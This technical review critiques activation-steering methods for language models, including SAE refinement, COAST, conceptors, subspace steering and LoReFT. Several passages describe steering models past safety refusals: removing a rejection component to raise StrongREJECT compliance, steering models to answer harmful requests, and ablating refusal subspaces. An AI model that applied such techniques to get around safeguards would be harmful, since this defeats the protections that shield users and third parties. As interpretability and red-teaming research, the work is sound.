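Zhao and colleagues report that filtering generally helps, but they compare the unfiltered vector with the best of four values of k for each behaviour. Picking the best of four noisy results on the same 50 prompts would show an improvement even if filtering did nothing. When the same k is used for every behaviour, DiffMean gains at most 3.7 points (11 of 300 prompts), which could easily be chance, and the probes get worse on average. Filtering also requires choosing k and an SAE, and both choices affect the vector.

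*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) describes a method that could remove a strong confound, because it relies on the entries' meanings. It subtracts entries whose descriptions look irrelevant and adds others that look useful:

v′ = α₁ v − α₂ v_noise + α₃ v_useful

The user now has to set three weights and trust the descriptions. Trusting them is risky, given that Jørgensen and Hansen improved SAE steering considerably just by selecting and labelling the entries differently.

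### Splitting a vector into parts

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) investigates why running an SAE on the steering vector itself to read off its parts can give misleading results. An SAE's entries can't be negative, so it has no natural way to represent a concept that the vector decreases. SAEs are also trained on whole activations, not on differences between them.

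Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead train a new SAE with only 16 entries on differences between activations. To get these differences, they match each token's activation from the texts with the concept to the most similar activation from the texts without it, and subtract one from the other. They interpret each entry by steering with it and having a language model describe how the replies change. Other language-model judges then discard entries that are irrelevant, unclear or redundant.

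They applied this to an "unsafe" vector, the difference between harmful and safe replies. In three of four settings, steering with it made the model no more willing to answer harmful requests. Some of the parts turned out to represent rejection, such as calling a request illegal. Hiramatsu and colleagues subtracted one of these with the orthogonalisation formula, rescaled the result, and scored the replies on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures from 0 to 1 how far a model complies with harmful requests:

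| Model and layer | No steering | DiffMean | DiffMean without the rejection part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

In the first result, removing one direction produced a large improvement. Orthogonalisation succeeds here because the subtracted part opposed the target, whereas in the personality experiment orthogonalisation was meant to protect something else. A control that removes a different part of similar size would confirm that the part's meaning matters.

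Hiramatsu and colleagues say that their decomposition isn't unique, because the parts depend on the SAE's random starting point, the sample of texts and the number of entries. With a second random seed, the first result was similar (0.373), but in the last setting the judges no longer found a rejection part. At layer 13 of Qwen, seven parts survived the filtering with 16 entries, and 33 survived with 128.

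Replacing the SAE with principal directions of the differences (found by singular value decomposition) gave another set of parts. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistent each part's effect was by comparing descriptions of the concept it introduced in 128 replies. The average similarity was 0.41 for the principal directions and 0.40 for the SAE's parts, so the two sets were about equally consistent by this measure. But the parts in the two sets had different meanings. Removing the rejection part found through principal directions raised the first StrongREJECT score only to 0.107.

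The SAE's parts add up to nearly the original vector, with an average cosine of 0.96. This is weak evidence for the individual parts, because other sets of directions in the same 16-dimensional space can have the same sum. The data may determine that space quite well without determining how to divide it. Hiramatsu and colleagues chose which part to remove by measuring each part's effect on a separate set of prompts, which makes this less of a problem in practice.

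### Aiming at a measured effect

A user can also choose a vector by what it makes the model write. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy introduced a method of this kind in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), using an SAE to measure the effects of steering. They generated text with and without steering, ran both through an SAE with 16,384 entries, and recorded how much the average value of each entry changed. Steering with an entry's direction can make the model write something other than what the entry detects. For example, one entry in Gemma-2-2B is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with its direction makes the model write the digits of years.

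They repeated the measurement for 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear model that predicts the changes ŷ from a steering vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

Each column Mⱼ of the matrix M describes how to raise entry j, and b is the average change that occurs whatever the vector. To target entry j, they use

s = Mⱼ/|Mⱼ| − Mb/|Mb|

The first term is the unit vector with the largest predicted effect on the target entry. The second term counteracts changes that steering tends to cause in general.

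They tested the method on nine topics, such as weddings and London, and multiplied a score for the topic by a score for coherence. With each method at its best strength, the method averaged 0.360, compared with 0.217 for DiffMean and 0.129 for the SAE entry's own direction. London accounts for part of the lead, since DiffMean almost never produced it. Without London, the averages are 0.338 and 0.238. In Gemma-2-9B the lead was smaller, at 0.338 to 0.253, and DiffMean did better on four topics.

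The formula doesn't explicitly require the other entries to stay unchanged. Chalnev and colleagues also tried adding this requirement by solving for a vector that raises entry j by 1 and leaves every other entry unchanged. That scored only 0.120, well below DiffMean. An activation in this model has 2,304 coordinates, too few to meet 16,384 requirements exactly. The standard solution, the pseudoinverse, also magnifies errors along directions that have little effect, much as the inverse covariance matrix does for a probe.

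Side effects do influence the measurements indirectly. Before measuring each training vector, the researchers scaled it to worsen the model's text prediction by a fixed amount. A vector that disrupts many things reaches this limit at a small size, so its recorded effect on the target is small. This may be better than listing side effects one by one, since it doesn't require a separate estimate of each.

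The method determines s once the user has picked an SAE and a target entry, but that choice can be quite arbitrary. The SAE for Gemma-2-9B had no entry for London, so Chalnev and colleagues combined the entries for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Someone else could reasonably have picked a different mixture and got a different vector.

### Minimising collateral damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, write the avoidance of side effects directly into the objective. Their method, COAST, starts from a DiffMean direction d and, for each activation h, looks for the new activation x that minimises

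(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to |x| = 1 and d · x = α

All three vectors have length 1, and the method restores the activation's original length afterwards. α sets the cosine between the new activation and d. If f is a randomly chosen direction for some other concept, and Σ is the average of ffᵀ, the objective equals the average squared change along such directions. Nobody has a complete list of these concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text. The objective then gives more weight to changes along directions in which activations are usually large.

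It is debatable whether this is the right cost. Suppose we drop the length requirement and look for a fixed vector v that minimises vᵀΣv subject to d · v = 1. The solution is proportional to

Σ⁻¹d

This is the same formula as for a discriminant classifier, so the criterion rotates DiffMean from a direction for writing a concept towards one for detecting it. It favours directions along which activations rarely vary. But we could just as reasonably want the steered activation to stay close to natural ones, and therefore minimise vᵀΣ⁻¹v. The solution is then proportional to Σd. For the earlier example of formality and length, with a correlation of 0.9 and a mean difference of (1, 0.80), the first solution lies at −20° from the formality axis and the second at 45°, so the two vectors are 64° apart.

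The most informative test compares COAST with plain rotation, which turns the activation towards d by the shortest route and so treats all side directions as equally costly. The target was to make the model answer harmful requests, and accuracy is the average over six short ability tests. The figures are averages over many steering strengths:

| Model | Success rate: rotation | Success rate: COAST | Accuracy: rotation | Accuracy: COAST |
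|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

On average, COAST gained 0.5 points in success rate and 0.1 in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also report that it was up to 20 points more accurate than ordinary vector addition at the same success rate. Plain rotation performs almost as well as COAST, so most of that advantage probably has little to do with Σ and may come from keeping the activation's length fixed.

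The test left the criterion little room to affect the result, so the near tie doesn't show that it is useless. COAST starts from plain rotation's answer and takes a single optimisation step. The researchers also capped the new activation's cosine with d at the magnitude of the old activation's cosine, so the changes were modest. Their other evidence is a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B. They obtained it by varying the steering strength, and almost any measure of the size of a change would grow with strength as accuracy falls.

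Given d, α and Σ, the problem normally has one best answer. But d is an ordinary DiffMean direction, so it carries any errors and confounds from the contrast pairs, and Σ depends on the reference text. Nguyen and colleagues point out that users can choose another text to reflect their own priorities, which at least makes the choice explicit.

### When is a direction unique?

None of these criteria is guaranteed to recover a concept's true direction. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that recovery is possible under stated conditions. Their result uses recorded activations, so it doesn't contradict Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that a vector can't be identified from behaviour.

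The method needs pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, but not in all of them. It describes the difference δ between the two activations as a sum of learned directions, the columns of a matrix W, with amounts c(δ). Training minimises

average of |δ − W c(δ)|², subject to: average number of non-zero amounts ≤ β

If the conditions hold and β equals the true average number of concepts that change, the columns of W are the concepts' writing directions, though their order, lengths and signs may differ.

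The limit on non-zero amounts makes the answer unique. Suppose formality has direction a and text length has direction b, and a third of the pairs differ only in formality, a third only in length, and a third in both. Describing these differences with the true directions, a and b, takes 1, 1 and 2 non-zero amounts, or 4/3 on average. If we use a and a + b instead, a change in length alone becomes (a + b) − a, which takes two amounts. A change in both also takes two, unless formality and length happen to change equally. The average rises to 5/3, so training should rule out a and a + b.

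| Condition | Do real data meet it? |
|---|---|
| Activations are a linear function of the concepts | Only for some concepts (not for the days of the week, for example) |
| No varying concept's direction is a combination of the others' | Plausible for carefully written pairs. Random pairs of sentences may differ in more concepts than there are dimensions |
| The changes cover every varying concept, with no fixed ratio between them | Depends on the pairs |
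| For any two varying concepts, some pairs change one and leave the other fixed | Depends on the pairs. It fails if formal texts always differ from informal ones in length |
| The amounts of change vary continuously | Not strictly for yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a text is in English or French |

The same example shows why the last condition matters. If formality and length always change by exactly one unit, a pair that differs in both needs only one amount of a + b. The wrong directions then also average 4/3, so the criterion can't be used to distinguish them from the right ones. Joshi and colleagues note that weaker conditions are also sufficient, so the result can still hold when one of these conditions fails.

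They tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a score that is 1 if the learned amounts match the concept labels perfectly. On four simple sets of word pairs, it scored 0.89 to 0.91. Its advantage was clearest when two concepts were correlated, where it scored 0.90 and a large standard SAE scored 0.58. On real text, it scored lower, with 0.76 for truthfulness, 0.71 for sycophancy, 0.62 for refusal and 0.82 for gender and profession in biographies. A supervised probe reached 1.00 for sycophancy and 0.90 for refusal, so the labels weren't what kept the scores low. Either the real data don't meet the conditions or training doesn't reach the best solution. Training also limits the sum of the absolute amounts as an approximation to counting the non-zero ones.

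The theorem also requires the number of learned directions to equal the number of varying concepts, but nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text. When Joshi and colleagues allowed more directions than concepts, the learned directions matched the true concepts substantially less well, but steering accuracy rose. They measured steering accuracy by how closely the direction of the steered activation matched that of the wanted one, not by text quality.

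## Does steering with a whole subspace work better?

When two variances are nearly equal, the data can determine a plane without determining any direction in it. A user could steer with the whole plane, but would also need a rule for how to use it. The steering rule adds a single vector, and a plane contains the opposite of every vector in it, so a formality plane doesn't specify which direction is more formal. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of subspace.

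### What counts as a concept's subspace?

Suppose activations have only three coordinates, which represent formality, length and topic. DiffMean might give (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0) on two datasets with different gaps in length. These estimates span the plane of formality and length.

Someone else might take the two directions along which formal texts vary most. Formal texts differ in topic and length but are all about equally formal, so these directions span the plane of length and topic, which leaves out formality. A third person might collect the directions that change the output's formality. If the gradient of the formality score is (1, 0, 0.3) on one prompt and (1, 0, −0.3) on another, the two gradients span the plane of formality and topic. All three could reasonably call their plane the formality subspace.

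*Beyond Single Concept Vector*, by Zhao and colleagues, starts from many estimates of one vector. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the directions along which activations on the concept's texts are largest. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) use the directions along which the differences between paired activations vary most. They first subtract the DiffMean vector, so their subspace need not contain it.

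*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) defines a subspace by its effect on the output, using gradients of the differences between answer-label logits. The part of a DiffMean vector inside this subspace had 93% to 104% of the full vector's effect on the answer labels, and the part outside had almost none. Random vectors from the same subspace had a much weaker effect on the labels, although they changed the output probabilities by a similar amount overall. A user would therefore still have needed DiffMean to find the right direction within the subspace.

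### A cloud of probes

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues turned their 1,000 probes for each concept into what they call a Gaussian Concept Subspace. They averaged the probe vectors to get a mean μ and computed the variance of each coordinate across the probes. The mean and variances define a normal distribution, from which they drew new vectors for the concept, usually within one standard deviation (1σ) of the mean.

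The method's "subspace" is a cloud that extends into every dimension, not a subspace in the usual sense. The method also treats the coordinates as independent, which discards the correlations that would reveal whether the probes lie along a line or a plane. In two dimensions, for example, the fitted cloud would be round even if all the probes differed only along the diagonal (1, 1).

The steering test used Llama-2-7B-Chat. A prompt asked for an angry film review, and the researchers steered towards joy at nine strengths. GPT-4o rated each review for joyfulness and for repetitive or chaotic text. They didn't steer with individual draws from the cloud. They averaged the draws and used the average, so this was steering with a single vector. These are the mean ratings over the nine strengths, with the highest joyfulness at any strength:

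| Vector | Mean joyfulness | Highest joyfulness | Mean disorder (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 1.33 | 1.80 | 5.07 |
| One probe trained on all the data | 2.01 | 3.02 | 5.22 |
| Average of draws within 1σ | 1.76 | 2.98 | 4.82 |
| Average of draws within 2σ | 1.92 | 2.63 | 5.32 |
| Average of draws within 3σ | 1.88 | 2.57 | 4.92 |
| Average of draws within 4σ | 1.81 | 2.72 | 4.85 |
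| Average of draws within 5σ | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.81 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the vectors from within 1σ balance joyfulness and fluency best. But the last five rows should be almost identical, because the cloud is symmetric around μ and the average of many draws is close to μ however far each draw is from it. The "bird" probes had cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 with one another. If the joy probes scatter about as much, an average of 1,000 draws has a cosine above 0.99 with μ in all five rows.

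The differences between these rows are therefore mostly noise in the test. At a strength of 0.064, the five averages scored between 1.68 and 2.98 for joyfulness, and the single probe scored 2.58. The results give no reason to prefer the cloud to one probe trained on all the data, though DiffMean looked worse than either.

### Conceptors

A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the strong directions in a set of activations and shrinks the weak ones. Herbert Jaeger devised conceptors to control recurrent neural networks, and Postmus and Abreu used them to steer language models in 2024. They trained one conceptor per task, such as giving antonyms or translating, and found that this worked better than adding vectors.

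Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues train each conceptor on texts from both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. If x₁, …, x_N are the activations on these texts, then

R = (1/N) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and C = R (R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Here α is the aperture, which sets how much the conceptor lets through. (It isn't the steering strength, which these formulas call β.) I is the identity matrix. Along a principal direction of R where the activations have mean square σ, the conceptor multiplies an activation by

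γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

This weight is always between 0 and 1. Suppose the mean squares along three directions are 9, 1 and 0.1:

| Mean square | Weight at α = 0.1 | Weight at α = 1 | Weight at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

At α = 1 the conceptor has no sharp cutoff between the directions it keeps and those it drops, and at α = 10 it lets nearly everything through.

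There are two ways to apply C to an activation z:

replacement: z′ = β C z

interpolation: z′ = (1 − β) z + β C z

For z = (3, −1, 0.3) and α = 1, replacement with β = 2 gives (5.4, −1.0, 0.05), while interpolation with β = 0.6 gives (2.82, −0.70, 0.14). Replacement nearly removes the third coordinate, and interpolation keeps almost half of it. Interpolation is gentler because it always keeps part of the original activation.

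Conceptors can also be combined like sets. The matrix I − C keeps what C removes, so a user can apply the conceptor for one concept while suppressing another. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried this with abortion and LGBTQ rights, using multiple-choice questions about political priorities. Applying the abortion conceptor while suppressing LGBTQ rights raised the probability of answers about only abortion from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the probability of answers about only LGBTQ rights from 0.31 to 0.22. The abortion conceptor by itself raised the probability of abortion-only answers to 0.25, so suppression mainly affected the answers about only LGBTQ rights.

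### Do conceptors steer better than vectors?

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared conceptors with two baselines on 500 new prompts. The win ratio is the share of prompts on which the steered reply scored higher on the target than the unsteered one, so chance would give about 0.50.

| Model | Concept | Conceptor | Their DiffMean | Plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
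| Gemma-2-2B | Political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Depression | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sentiment | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Political leaning | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Depression | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With 500 prompts, a win ratio has a standard error of about 0.022. The conceptor's lead is therefore real for sentiment in both models and for political leaning in the larger one. Its win ratio of 0.53 for political leaning in the smaller model could easily be due to chance.

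The 500-prompt results are much better evidence than their earlier tests on 50 prompts, which showed a wider lead. In those tests, conceptors had win ratios of 0.70 to 0.82 at most layers of Gemma-2-2B, and the baselines had 0.50 to 0.62. But at each layer they kept the best of 63 combinations of aperture and strength for the conceptor and the best of only four strengths for each baseline. Even if no method had any effect, picking the best would give about 0.67 for the conceptor and 0.57 for a baseline, assuming the settings were independent.

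The bigger problem is the baselines. Plain addition adds the average activation over all the training texts, positive and negative together. The baseline labelled DiffMean uses the same average minus the average on random sentences. Neither vector points towards positive or negative sentiment, so there's little reason to expect either to beat 0.50 by much.

They chose these baselines because their goal is unusual. On a positive prompt, a win is a more positive reply, and on a negative prompt it appears to be a more negative one. The aim is to intensify whichever sentiment is already there. The usual DiffMean, positive minus negative, can't do that with a fixed sign, as their own comparison on Gemma-2-2B confirms:

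| Method | Win ratio on positive prompts | Win ratio on negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Usual DiffMean | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Usual DiffMean, sign reversed | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues interpret the low numbers as a failure of DiffMean, but a user who wants positive replies would count 0.16 as a success, because steering rarely made replies to negative prompts more negative. A user who wants to intensify the sentiment could choose the sign of the steering vector to suit each prompt. DiffMean would then average 0.68 over the two kinds of prompt, compared with 0.62 for the conceptor. The comparison seems to use only about 25 prompts of each kind, so this is effectively a tie.

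### Why a filter can't choose an end

The ten strongest directions in the sentiment texts span a subspace that contains at least 95% of the squared length of the usual DiffMean vector in both Gemma models. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude from this that a conceptor can achieve any effect that adding a vector can, but this doesn't follow, because a conceptor multiplies the model's activations by a matrix instead of adding a vector to them.

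In the earlier example, suppose the second coordinate of z = (3, −1, 0.3) represents sentiment, with negative values for negative sentiment. Adding (0, 3, 0) changes it from −1 to 2. A conceptor multiplies this coordinate by a number that is never negative, so it can't make the coordinate positive. Interpolation leaves it between −1 and 0, and replacement can make it −1 or −5. More generally, C(−z) = −Cz, so a conceptor treats the two ends of every direction alike. Making replies more positive regardless of the prompt requires something that distinguishes the ends, such as the sign of the DiffMean vector.

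A conceptor can still change the text by removing competing information, so that the concept makes up a larger share of the activation. The political results seem to fit this pattern, since the model became more political without moving reliably to one side. On multiple-choice questions, the conceptor raised the share of left-leaning answers from 70% to 84% and reduced neutral answers from 8% to zero. When each prompt began with an instruction to be a Republican, left-leaning answers rose from 50% to 54%, right-leaning answers rose from 44% to 46%, and neutral answers again fell to zero.

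Another filter, the spectral editing method SEA, has done poorly when the steered text had to express a concept that the prompt hadn't asked for. SEA keeps directions aligned with the target texts and discards those aligned with the reference texts. Like any filter of this kind, it can't add a concept that is almost absent from an activation. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested it on AxBench concepts in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scoring replies from 0 to 2. SEA scored 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.24 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for the unsteered models and 0.41 and 0.48 for DiffMean.

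The evidence that conceptors are safer is also weaker than the headline comparison suggests. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues count a setting as broken if its replies are on average more than twice as long as the unsteered ones. Output broke in 13% of settings with interpolation, 30% with their DiffMean, 38% with replacement and 58% with plain addition. In their introduction, they compare the 13% with the 58%. But interpolation's median win ratio in Gemma-2-2B was only 0.40 for sentiment and 0.38 for political leaning, so at a typical setting it weakened the concept more often than it strengthened it. Replacement had medians of 0.52 and 0.50, but broke output more often than their DiffMean. The percentages also depend on which strengths the researchers included for each method, so a fair comparison would measure how often each method breaks output when all of them have the same effect on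 the target concept.

It is also unclear how much of a conceptor is specific to its concept. The sum of a conceptor's weights measures its effective number of dimensions, which can't exceed the number of training sentences, in this case 200. At an aperture of α = 10, the sentiment conceptor in Gemma-2-2B had 196.4 effective dimensions, averaged over layers. The conceptors for political leaning and depression had 197.3 and 197.8. At this aperture, each conceptor keeps almost everything that its training sentences span, including grammar, topic and other features common to English sentences, so its size reflects the number of sentences more than the complexity of the concept. The steering tests included apertures as small as 0.001, which give much smaller conceptors, but the ranking of directions by weight is the same at every aperture.

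### Concepts with many values

A concept such as animals has hundreds of members and no obvious opposite, unlike sentiment, which runs from negative to positive. Steering with a single vector might make a model write about dogs every time. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests whether subspaces cover such concepts better, using six examples: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years.

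Most of their methods produce an affine subspace, which is a subspace moved away from the origin. Its points are

s = Lz + b

where the k columns of L are the directions, z is a list of k coordinates, and b is an offset, set to the average activation just before a word for a member of the concept. One method gets the directions from the differences between the averages for individual members, such as "lion" minus "owl". To steer, the researchers draw z at random and mix the resulting point into the activation:

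h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

They steer replies to ordinary instructions with 30 such points per prompt. A language model gives each reply AxBench's three ratings (concept, fluency and relevance). It also lists every member of the concept that the replies mention, and a variety score measures how evenly these are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to member i. If every reply mentions a lion, H is 0. The researchers compute H for individual members and again for categories such as birds and mammals, scale each to run from 0 to 1, and add them. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four ratings.

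The columns below compare a single DiffMean vector with the affine subspace built from differences between members:

| Model | Concept: vector | Concept: subspace | Variety: vector | Variety: subspace | Overall: vector | Overall: subspace | Overall: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.63 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 1.53 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.75 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
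| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 0.74 | 1.26 | 1.61 |

The subspace has a higher overall score than the single vector in every model, mainly because the single vector's concept score is 0.27 to 1.01 lower. Replies steered with the single vector often don't mention the concept at all. Their variety score is only 0.07 to 0.16 lower.

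Nor is the number of dimensions the main reason. Appapogu and colleagues tested 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, and the scores of the affine methods hardly changed. The offset mattered much more. When they set b to zero, scores fell in all four models. Rearranging the steering formula shows why:

h′ = h + α(b − h) + αLz

The term α(b − h) moves every activation towards the average for the concept, and αLz adds random variation around that average. If b = 0, the formula shrinks the activation and adds a random vector that is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so it doesn't consistently move activations towards the concept.

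The benchmark treats a single vector as a one-dimensional subspace with b = 0. If the researchers sample the coefficient by the stated formula, it is negative half the time, which steers the model away from the concept. They also mix the vector in instead of adding it, because addition made the replies collapse onto a few members of the concept. That is a real drawback, but they don't report scores for addition. The results for ReFT-r1 suggest that this setup affects the scores. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as DiffMean on AxBench, which uses addition, but lower than DiffMean in all four models here.

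The choice of layer may also disadvantage single vectors. Appapogu and colleagues used one fixed layer per model, such as layer 53 in Gemma-3-27B. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that testing at only one layer can make single vectors look unreliable even when they work well at another layer.

To check whether the directions mattered, Appapogu and colleagues kept the offset but varied the activation equally in all directions. In Gemma-3-1B this scored 1.39, better than any single vector and not far below the subspaces. In the other three models it scored only 0.31 to 0.63, so the directions matter there. But randomly varying thousands of dimensions also moves an activation much further from the average than varying a few by the same amount each, which could account for part of the low scores. A more useful control would steer with the offset alone. If that scored as well on the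 concept and only slightly worse on variety, the subspace would add little beyond a well-chosen point.

For days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, the researchers also sampled from a curve through the seven averages. In Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93, against 1.87 for prompting and 1.76 to 1.84 for affine subspaces. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.71, lower than the affine subspaces (1.75 to 1.81) and prompting (1.86). Across all six concepts, prompting did best in every model except the smallest.

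### Subspaces that push

A method can combine the two ingredients by learning both a subspace and where to move within it. LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning), which Yang and colleagues include among the methods they evaluate, does this by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts three quantities in

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R (not the matrix of the same name in a conceptor) has k perpendicular rows of length 1, which span the subspace. The method replaces the activation's coordinates in the subspace, Rh, with Wh + b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

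Simpler interventions are special cases of LoReFT. If W = 0 and b = 0, the formula removes the activation's component in the subspace. If W = 0 and b is not zero, it sets the activation's coordinates in the subspace to fixed values. If W = R, it reduces to h + Rᵀb, which is ordinary steering with the fixed vector Rᵀb. LoReFT can therefore do anything a fixed vector can, and can also vary the change with the activation.

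The formula also shows precisely how a subspace can be better determined than the directions in it. If Q is any rotation of the k coordinates, replacing R, W and b with QR, QW and Qb leaves h′ exactly the same. Two training runs could find completely different rows and still make identical edits, so the individual rows have no meaning of their own. LoReFT's flexibility requires data, because with k = 4 and 4,096 dimensions it has 32,772 trainable numbers, eight times as many as a steering vector. Nothing in the formula prevents it from learning a confound in the training texts.

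Xenos and colleagues use a subspace for a more modest purpose, to clean a single vector before adding it. Their method needs texts for several concepts. For target concept t:

1. Subtract the average of all the concepts' mean activations from the mean for t. Call the result δ.
2. Compute S_t, the average of xxᵀ over the target's texts, where x is an activation minus that same overall average. Do the same for every other concept.
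3. Find the k leading eigenvectors of S_t − r × (average S of the other concepts). These are directions along which the target's activations are large and those of the other concepts are small. The number r sets how heavily the other concepts count.
4. Project δ onto these k directions, and steer with the result.

The subspace determines what to remove from δ, and δ supplies the direction and the sign. To test the method, Xenos and colleagues took ten AxBench concepts and drew about 90% of the training texts from a single cluster of topics. The unprojected δ had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Projection reduced the cosine to 0.07 and raised the score to 0.543, recovering most of the loss without topic labels. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583.

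When topics were naturally balanced, projection raised the score only from 0.565 to about 0.62. The subspace therefore helps mainly when the data contain a confound, and it can detect the confound only if the other concepts' texts vary in the same way.

Across the benchmark, projected vectors in Gemma-2-9B scored 0.84 with k and r tuned for each concept and 0.70 with both fixed. DiffMean scored 0.48, and prompting scored 1.03. Part of the gain over DiffMean comes from subtracting the average over many concepts instead of using a single reference set.

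### The cost of more dimensions

A larger subspace can hold more of the target concept, but also more of everything else. If a subspace has perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_k of length 1, the share of another concept's unit vector u that lies inside it is

(u · b₁)² + … + (u · b_k)²

Each extra direction can only increase this sum. If u has a cosine of 0.3 with each direction, one direction contains 9% of u, and ten contain 90%.

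Real subspaces overlap. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured the average of this share for the ten strongest directions of each concept and found about 0.34 between sentiment and depression and 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces in a model with 2,304 dimensions would average only 0.004. Part of the overlap probably comes from the average activation common to all texts, which the researchers don't subtract. If both concepts' ten directions include it, it adds about 0.1 to the average share.

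Sharma and colleagues measured what such overlaps do to behaviour. They studied five kinds of request that models tend to refuse, such as requests for pirated material, explicit content or help with a scam. For each request, one prompt told the model to comply and another told it to follow its safety policies. They took the two leading directions of the differences between these prompts and removed them from the activation:

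h′ = h − BBᵀh

where the columns of B are the two directions. They then measured the change in the log-odds of "REFUSE" against "COMPLY", both for the same kind of request and for the other four.

In Llama-3-8B, removing a category's subspace changed these log-odds by an average of 4.06 for that category and 3.71 for the others. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B showed almost the same lack of selectivity. Removing random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, so the choice of directions matters, but the categories' directions hardly distinguish one category from another.

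The effect on other categories grew with the number of dimensions in Gemma-2-9B:

| Dimensions removed | Effect on the same category | Average effect on other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

Adding a second dimension doubled the target effect but tripled the side effects. Adding a third increased only the side effects. Steering with one dimension was the most selective but had a weak effect, so Sharma and colleagues prefer two. Weakening the two-dimensional intervention didn't make it selective, since its side effects remained about as large as its target effect.

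These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for behaviours that are less alike, because all five categories involve the same decision, whether to refuse, measured by the same log-odds. In a second test on eight categories of harmful request, removing the subspace for sexual content from Gemma-2-9B lowered the log-odds of refusal by 3.7 to 4.2 in every category, even though that subspace barely overlapped with the others. The intervention evidently changed a general tendency to refuse. Removing a subspace also differs from pushing within it, so the table doesn't show how much an affine subspace or LoReFT would disturb other behaviours.

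A further question is whether the categories have separate subspaces at all. Sharma and colleagues recomputed each category's plane from random resamples of its training requests. They call the planes stable because the resampled versions overlapped hundreds of times more than random planes do. A more informative comparison is with the planes of other categories (1 means identical):

| Model | Overlap between resampled planes for the same category | Overlap between different categories |
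|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In two of the three models, a category's plane is no more similar to its own resampled version than to another category's plane. (The first column is for one layer and the second averages over twelve, so small differences mean little.) Sharma and colleagues chose planes because the leading variances were too close together for a single direction to be stable. A plane is also unstable if the third variance is close to the second. Each category had only about 60 training requests, and repeating the comparison with several hundred would show whether the planes become more stable and more distinct from one another.
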